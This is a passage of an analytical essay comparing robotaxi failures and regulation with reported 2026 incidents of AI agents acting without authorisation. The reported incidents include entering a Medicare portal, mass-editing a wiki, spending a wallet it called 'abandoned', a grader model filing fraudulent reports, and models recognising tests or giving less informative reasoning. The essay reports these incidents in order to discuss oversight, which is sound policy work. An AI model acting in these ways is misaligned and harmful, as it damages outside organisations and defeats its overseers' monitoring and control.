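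**Public video** appears in most of the cases, including several where officials did not restrict the cars. Arizona's governor wrote that he found the Tempe footage "disturbing and alarming", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Governor directs ADOT to suspend Uber's ability to test autonomous cars* (2018). In May 2026 a rider posted a video and wrote that his Waymo had "blasted through cones" and sped away from police, SFist (2026) reported. In the November clip, a highway patrol officer swerved in front of a Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter. People also filmed the stalled cars during the power cut, but no restriction followed. When officials suspended Cruise, they acted on footage that the public had not seen.

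Video probably matters most for getting an agency to look into an incident. The 2026 rules make this route official by letting the DMV demand details of an incident, even one without a crash, that it learns about from a credible report on a "publicly accessible" platform.

Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV's narrower options include cutting a company's hours of service or requiring a person in the car. It can impose such limits at once if there is an "imminent hazard". For an "unreasonable risk", which, according to Inside Global Tech, the rules do not define, it must normally give 30 days' notice.

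If a regulator acts early and turns out to be wrong, a narrow restriction does less harm than a broad one. Waymo could ask for a hearing within five days of the freeway order, and the DMV would have to hold it within 21 days of the request, though the order would stay in force. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that Waymo has addressed the deficiencies. An unnecessary freeway ban might therefore mean only a few weeks of slower trips for Waymo. That may well explain why the DMV acted in November 2026 before anyone was hurt.

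The rules also allow the DMV to take the more drastic step of immediately suspending cars under an open federal recall of their driving system, without finding that they are dangerous. If Waymo's latest freeway recall counts as open, the department could arguably take the affected cars in California off city streets too. This would be excessive for a freeway fault. It could also discourage companies from filing a recall before they have installed the fix, even though the public benefits from hearing about a defect early.

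One rule fits all seven cases fairly well. Officials limit a service when they have a suitable power and a moving car has hit someone or could easily have done so. Stationary cars that block the road don't meet this test, even when they block an ambulance. The Fourth of July jam in San Francisco also fits the rule, because the DMV already had its new powers but does not appear to have used them.

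But this rule was drawn from these seven cases, so they can't also test it. Five yes-or-no triggers allow 32 combinations, and seven cases can show at most seven of them. The California DMV imposed three of the four restrictions, so any pattern could reflect how one department works. The cases were also included because they became well known. Filmed incidents are more likely to become well known, so this selection exaggerates the importance of video, and it leaves out problems that officials settled with a telephone call. A better test would take every serious complaint an agency received over several years and check which ones led to a restriction.

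### Who was in control

The same cases look different when sorted by whether anyone could stop the failure, rather than by how regulators responded.

| Case | Did the system recognise its failure? | Could a person stop it in time? | Was the harm bounded? | Could the operator prevent a repetition across the fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Too late: it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact | Probably, but the operator was looking down | Yes: one collision, though fatal | Yes: Uber parked its cars the next day |
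| Cruise and the fire truck | Partly: it detected the risk and braked | No: nobody was at the wheel and remote help was too slow | Yes: one injury, not severe | Only partly: half the fleet kept driving |
| Cruise dragging | No: it recorded a side impact | No: staff connected after the car had moved off | Yes: the car stopped after about 20 feet | Yes, but Cruise kept its cars on the road for three weeks |
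| Tesla crashes | Mostly unknown: the public narratives say little about the software | Sometimes, but monitors were present at 17 crashes | So far: no severe injury known | Unknown: Tesla has not published enough about causes and fixes |
| School buses | Not in the autumn; in January the software flagged its uncertainty | In January, yes, but the assistant gave the wrong answer | So far: each pass was brief and hurt nobody | Not with the update: incidents continued |
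| Power cut | Often: cars requested help at dark signals | Not quickly enough: requests overwhelmed the staff | Mostly: the jam ended that night, but it delayed emergency crews | Partly: Waymo changed how cars treat dark signals, but crowds caused another jam |
| Freeway closures | Not reliably: some cars may have missed the closure | Sometimes: police blocked one car's way | So far: no collisions | Only by keeping cars off freeways |

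All seven are contained failures under the strict definition of loss of control, because people could still switch off the cars and take them off the road. The definition does not measure severity. Uber's crash, which killed a woman, is the clearest example of containment because it was a single event and the company had parked every car by the following day.

"So far" is also a weaker answer than "yes". In the power cut, the cars were standing still, which limited the harm the fault could cause. But in a closed freeway lane, the absence of injuries depended on where the workers happened to be.

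The cars' ability to detect when they needed help improved safety less than one might expect, because safety also depended on the people and procedures that responded. During the power cut, cars sent requests for help but received it too late, and in the January school-bus incident the car received a wrong answer.

### Seven seconds, and a fault that keeps returning

Two cases are the hardest to classify as either contained failure or loss of control. The first is the roughly seven seconds when the Cruise car moved with a woman underneath it. Nobody was inside to brake, and remote staff connected only partway through. If loss of control simply means that nobody can direct or stop a system, Cruise had lost control of that car.

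It is more useful to ask what would have ended the episode than to exclude such cases by requiring a minimum duration. A minimum would rule out the many ordinary crashes in which nobody can do anything for a second or two, but any number would be arbitrary, and a car can kill someone in less than seven seconds. A difference in wheel speed ended this episode. Without it, the car would still have had a programmed limit of 100 feet or one block, and at its top speed of 7.7 miles an hour it would have covered 100 feet in about nine seconds. The failure therefore had a built-in end, which is a good reason to call it contained. But Cruise had set that limit for a car looking for somewhere to stop, and it was far too long for a car with a person under it.

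With the freeway fault, by contrast, Waymo had plenty of time to stop its cars and did so twice. It fully controlled whether they drove on freeways, but not how they drove there.

The power to stop the cars is enough if someone is willing to use it, but using it gets harder as a service grows. Waymo carries passengers on more than half a million trips a week, and stopping a fleet of 20,000 cars would disrupt many more people than stopping today's fleet. If a halt became so disruptive that neither the company nor a regulator would order one, people would still have formal control, but the fault would continue. Waymo's freeway service has not reached that point, because both the company and the DMV were prepared to stop it. The school-bus fault is closer to that point, because incidents continued after the update and Waymo is not known to have kept its cars off the road at the times Austin's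 schools requested.

A failure can reasonably be considered contained if, after a fix fails, people stop the affected kind of driving until they have evidence of a better fix. If the cars keep driving through one failed fix after another, the ability to stop them improves safety very little.

### The forecast after the first 737 MAX crash

No robotaxi regulator appears to have published a forecast of how many people a known fault would hurt if left unfixed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made one for the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, about 17 months after the model began carrying passengers, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020). A faulty sensor had apparently caused an automatic control system, MCAS, to push the nose down.

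The FAA responded on 7 November with a directive that required airlines to make pilots aware of the recovery procedure but did not mention MCAS. On 3 December the agency completed a risk assessment, which a congressional committee released a year later. The assessment projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the flaw remained, FlightGlobal reported. It assumed a total of 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to follow the directive. It also assumed that the other 99% would react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

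The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. The agency completed another assessment two days later and grounded the aircraft on 13 March, 100 days after the first forecast.

The forecast of 15 crashes makes the decision look harder to understand than it is. Nobody intended to leave the flaw in place for the life of the fleet, and Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, said the assessment was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix it. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years with all 4,800 aircraft flying, there would be one every two years. Fewer than 400 aircraft were in service at the time, so the forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a crash in the 97 days before the second crash. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

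The second crash came so soon that a forecast that was too low is a much more likely explanation than very bad luck. The assumption about pilots is an obvious possible cause. If the calculation simply multiplied by the pilots' failure rate, a rate of 10% instead of 1% would have raised the projection from 15 crashes to 150. Uber made a similar mistake in Tempe when it relied on a person to respond quickly to an emergency that the automation had not handled.

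The FAA also handled the assessment poorly. Roll Call (2019) reported that the agency said it had used the assessment to validate its decision to issue the directive, but it had issued the directive 26 days before completing the assessment. A later National Academies review found that the FAA had "only one recognized subject-matter expert" in the method and no formal training in it, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. One critic quoted in The Columbian complained that the agency had refused to discuss the inputs to its 737 MAX assessment with the reviewers.

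Despite these problems, an explicit estimate is useful because other people can find the assumption that matters and argue about it. A similar rough estimate is possible for Waymo's freeway fault. Its filings list 11 incursions in the 40 days to 9 November 2026, or about 100 a year at that rate. If one in 100 led to a collision with a worker, Waymo cars would hit about one worker a year, and a fleet five times as large would hit about five. If the chance were one in 1,000, the present fleet would hit about one worker every ten years.

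Nobody outside Waymo can say which of these is closer, but the company's recordings should show how near the cars came to workers, how fast they were going and whether they had started to brake. The DMV could ask for those figures before it lets the cars back on freeways. It could also decide in advance what estimate would make it bar the cars again, rather than wait for a collision, as the FAA in effect waited for a second crash.

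## What robotaxis can and cannot teach about other AI systems

Waymo's recordings make this kind of forecast possible for its freeway fault. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on computers and websites with little supervision, leave records too. But in 2026 OpenAI took months to discover from its records that some of its agents had entered other organisations' systems. Robotaxis are a poor guide to how such agents fail but a better one to how companies and regulators respond, because the people involved face similar incentives.

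### The case for treating robotaxis as a warning

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made the best-known version of this argument. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argued that driving software and language models share weaknesses because both make statistical guesses based on their training data.

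She drew five lessons from the cars. First, automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer instead of removing it. Second, failures are hard to predict. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no obvious reason, and a year later the cause was still unknown. Third, software handles uncertainty badly. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and that car hit it. Fourth, models go out of date or are used in situations they were not built for. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into an articulated bus after its software estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary one. Fifth, a precaution that makes sense for one car can harm the city around it, as when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and caused a traffic jam.

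Cummings wanted agencies to issue permits for AI systems and to set operating limits themselves instead of deferring to industry. She did not want a ban or a pause. She has since applied the five lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker" (Cummings, in *Deploying AI*). In a 2025 keynote, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she used California crash data to draw lessons for designing and testing AI.

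Her technical argument has held up less well than her advice to regulators. In 2023 she thought language models could not cope with missing information. The OpenAI agents of 2026 went wrong in almost the opposite way, by being good at getting information that nobody had allowed them to have.

Her point about testing holds up better. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, concedes that some failures appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Waymo learned the same from its cars' failures around school buses. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* adds that short tests can miss what a model does when it has long-term goals, tools or conflicting instructions.

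Backups also fail in both fields. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. A second AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct. Its error resembles that of the Waymo assistant in Michigan who answered "No" when a car asked whether it was looking at a school bus. The grader's mistake may be worse, because grades can shape how a model behaves from then on, while the assistant's answer affected one car on one morning. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whom Forlini quotes, thinks that earlier training may have rewarded successful cheating in this way.

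### The case against

A company can run thousands of copies of an agent's model at once, while a car can be in only one place. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German wiki about coding (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). They made more than 15,000 edits to it (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The agents that breached Hugging Face also reached at least 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026). A fault in Waymo's software can also affect every car in the fleet, but a fault in how the cars respond to school buses, for example, has no effect until a car approaches one.

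AI agents have no equivalent of a crash rate per million miles, because nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring how much they are used. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X, or about one in 260. But people mostly share the transcripts they find striking, so the true rate is presumably far lower. The number of incidents also rose almost fivefold in six months, which could reflect worse behaviour, more use or more interest in the subject. Measuring use by the number of tasks would be an improvement, but one task may take ten seconds and another a week.

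Harm from an agent can also go unseen. A bystander called for help within minutes of the Cruise crash, but when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian agency's Medicare portal, nobody at the agency appears to have noticed until OpenAI wrote to them. Stopping the system doesn't always end the harm, either. A parked car does no further harm unless it blocks an ambulance, but stopping an agent doesn't delete the data it has copied. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), other people can run the model, and the developer can't switch off their copies.

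The most important difference is that a capable model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. A robotaxi drives the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, unless someone programs it otherwise, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they made its diesel cars emit less during tests. One way to check whether a model has recognised a test is to read the reasoning it writes as it works, but OpenAI found that this reasoning had become substantially less informative about possible misbehaviour in its model GPT-6 Astra (Fortune, 2026).

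Calculating how many miles a robotaxi fleet must drive without a death to show that it is safe assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. That assumption works for cars but is less reliable for an AI agent that keeps trying after a website blocks it. Such an agent will fail most often where safeguards are weakest, so a long clean record may only mean that it has not yet encountered a weak safeguard.

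These objections are strong enough to rule out applying robotaxi figures to other AI systems. Waymo's data cannot be used to estimate how often an agent will break into something. But deployment rules for robotaxis can still be relevant to AI models that have not been released. Several of the OpenAI incidents happened while the company was training or evaluating such models. Uber's car in Tempe was also a test car, and it killed someone because Uber was testing it on a public road. An evaluation with access to the live internet exposes outsiders in much the same way.

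### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

OpenAI began publishing such cases systematically on 16 September 2026, when it released six reports along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its voluntary disclosure rules. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts in ways its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. A month later the total had reached 19. The cases ranged from January to 6 October, but most were from May or June, and Forlini notes that OpenAI typically discovered or disclosed them months afterwards.

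Four of the 19 appeared in the week of 16 October. All four had happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. It rated two as critical, including the hospital bed case. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that did not belong to it. Its written reasoning covered whether it had permission and ended with the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned".

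The delay after the Medicare portal breach is OpenAI's best documented, because the Australian government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and texts in parliament. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then entered a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates that followed, shown here beside Cruise's.

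| Stage | Cruise, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the event to the company's knowledge | Overnight | Up to 54 days (by 12 August) |
| From the company's knowledge to the authority's | About 10 days for the California DMV | At least 29 days (10 September) |
| From the authority's knowledge to an official limit | 11 days | No limit known |

OpenAI's second delay was about three times as long as Cruise's and is harder to excuse. Services Australia later confirmed that its portal had a weakness, which others could have found and used during the four weeks when OpenAI had a record of it. But Cruise behaved worse in one respect. Its staff met officials who had not noticed the dragging and did not tell them about it, whereas OpenAI's first email described in substance what the model had done. OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

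Nothing in the Cruise case corresponds to the 54 days. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only by searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened that search.

The government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after it arrived. San Francisco's dispatchers had the opposite problem during the 2025 power cut, when they had to wait for a company to answer, but both cases show how much depends on someone being there to respond.

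The incident's direct effects were minor, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called it "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee, White reported in October in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Australia had no permit to suspend, but in November its government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

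### What the law requires after a serious incident

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The first row of the table combines the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

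| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models (Article 55 and the code) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive harm | Authority in the country where it happened | No routine publication |
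| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the urgent cases | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report |

Article 55 is in force, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A breach can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes Article 73 as "an early warning system". That article was also due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's was due to follow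 on 1 January 2027.

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all.

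OpenAI's filings suggest how hard the definition is to apply. OpenAI reported the takeover of the German wiki to the Commission, although nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). But it filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that similar future incidents may not be.

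The federal crash-reporting order for robotaxis is cruder than the AI Act, but it works better for deciding which incidents to report. A collision triggers a report, so the company doesn't have to judge how serious the event was for society. The AI Act leaves that judgment largely to the company, which has an incentive not to report.

California's definition is narrower still. It covers deaths or injuries that result from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually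 cover these events". He is almost certainly right about the Medicare breach, because it injured nobody. He may be wrong about cases in which a model misled OpenAI itself, such as the one in October, when a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation. But someone would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe more likely.

Unlike NHTSA's order, the EU's code takes account of near misses. Hennis found that three of its measures refer to them, for example as a reason for a company to reassess its whole safety framework. But companies keep that information to themselves unless an incident is serious enough to report. The code also lists monitoring public forums as a way to find misuse, and such monitoring could have revealed the wiki takeover early.

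The AI Office has also sought information beyond incident reports. By October it had asked OpenAI for more information about Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. It found the information the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these events.

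### The June withdrawal, and thresholds that companies set

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, the strongest official action against a general-purpose model so far. The action was unrelated to any incident report. The models returned on 1 July (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Stratfor reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations, and that OpenAI said the same day that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted organisations.

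Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted it, and the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for deciding when a model was too dangerous. In its defence, the department acted before any known harm, as critics had wanted the California DMV to do for years, and it restored access in stages.

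Still, the DMV's freeway order of November 2026 is the better model. The DMV named the roads and the behaviour that worried it, Waymo could ask for a hearing, and the order set a condition for return, although "imminent hazard" is also a vague phrase. With Anthropic's models, outsiders can't tell what had changed by 1 July. The government reportedly settled a framework for reviewing new models in early August and then declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress considers it a licensing system that is "voluntary" only in name. Just Security sees promise in the June executive order behind the framework, which calls for a government benchmark of dangerous cybersecurity capability, but objects that the order does not make the review binding. There may be good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep developers and the public from knowing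 what result would keep a model off the market.

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous capability, and a model that reaches one must have stronger safeguards before release or, at the highest level, during development. California's threshold for robotaxis is different because the state asks a company for evidence that its system is safe. A car that drives better is generally safer, but a model that gets better at programming can do more damage when it goes wrong, even if it goes wrong less often.

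Waymo and OpenAI share a weakness in that each company judges its own results. After the Hugging Face breach, several safety experts said that OpenAI's models might already have passed the company's own limits (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). In a statement quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI has since conceded that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. No outside body has to agree that this evidence is good enough, much as Waymo chooses its own criteria for "unreasonable risk".

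### Four tools that might transfer

Staged permits would carry over fairly naturally to AI agents. An agent could begin in a sealed environment, move on to real websites with a person approving each consequential action, and only then work unsupervised. Developers would need a permit from the first test that touches outside systems, not from release. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by blocking its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

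The obstacle is deciding when an agent is ready for the next stage. To show that an agent enters someone else's system less than once in a million tasks, a regulator would need about 3 million tasks with no such entry, by the arithmetic used for road deaths. If monitoring catches only half of the entries, the regulator would need 6 million tasks with none detected. A company that runs billions of tasks can easily reach either number. But the result is weak evidence if the tasks are easier than real ones, or if the agent behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested.

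A limit on one function, like the freeway ban, would do the most good soonest because it works even when engineers don't understand the fault. For agents, the useful limits are on access to the internet, payments and passwords. Limits on subject matter would achieve little, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal had an innocent assignment. But access is also what makes agents worth paying for, so limiting it costs a developer more than losing freeways costs Waymo. The developer may also be unable to enforce the limit when customers run agents on their own computers.

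Mandatory reporting needs a trigger as clear as a collision. A reasonable candidate would be an agent entering a system without the owner's permission, regardless of the damage. Under NHTSA's five-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by about 17 August instead of 10 September. But the deadline would not have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. A reporting law would have to require companies to monitor their agents, or it would reward those that don't look for incidents. NHTSA's crash data already have a mild form of this problem.

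Proof of a fix before return is the hardest of the four to transfer. For Waymo, the DMV can ask how the updated cars handle closed lanes. A regulator could ask a developer to rerun the June tasks thousands of times in a realistic copy of the internet and count how often an agent tries to get past a block. But models change quickly. The model that spent the cryptocurrency in June belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family. By the time Fortune reported the case in October, GPT-6 Astra had replaced it as OpenAI's flagship, so proof about the old model would have been little evidence about the one in use. Someone also has to judge the thousands of runs. If another AI model does it, the regulator needs evidence about that model too, and OpenAI's October case involved a grader.
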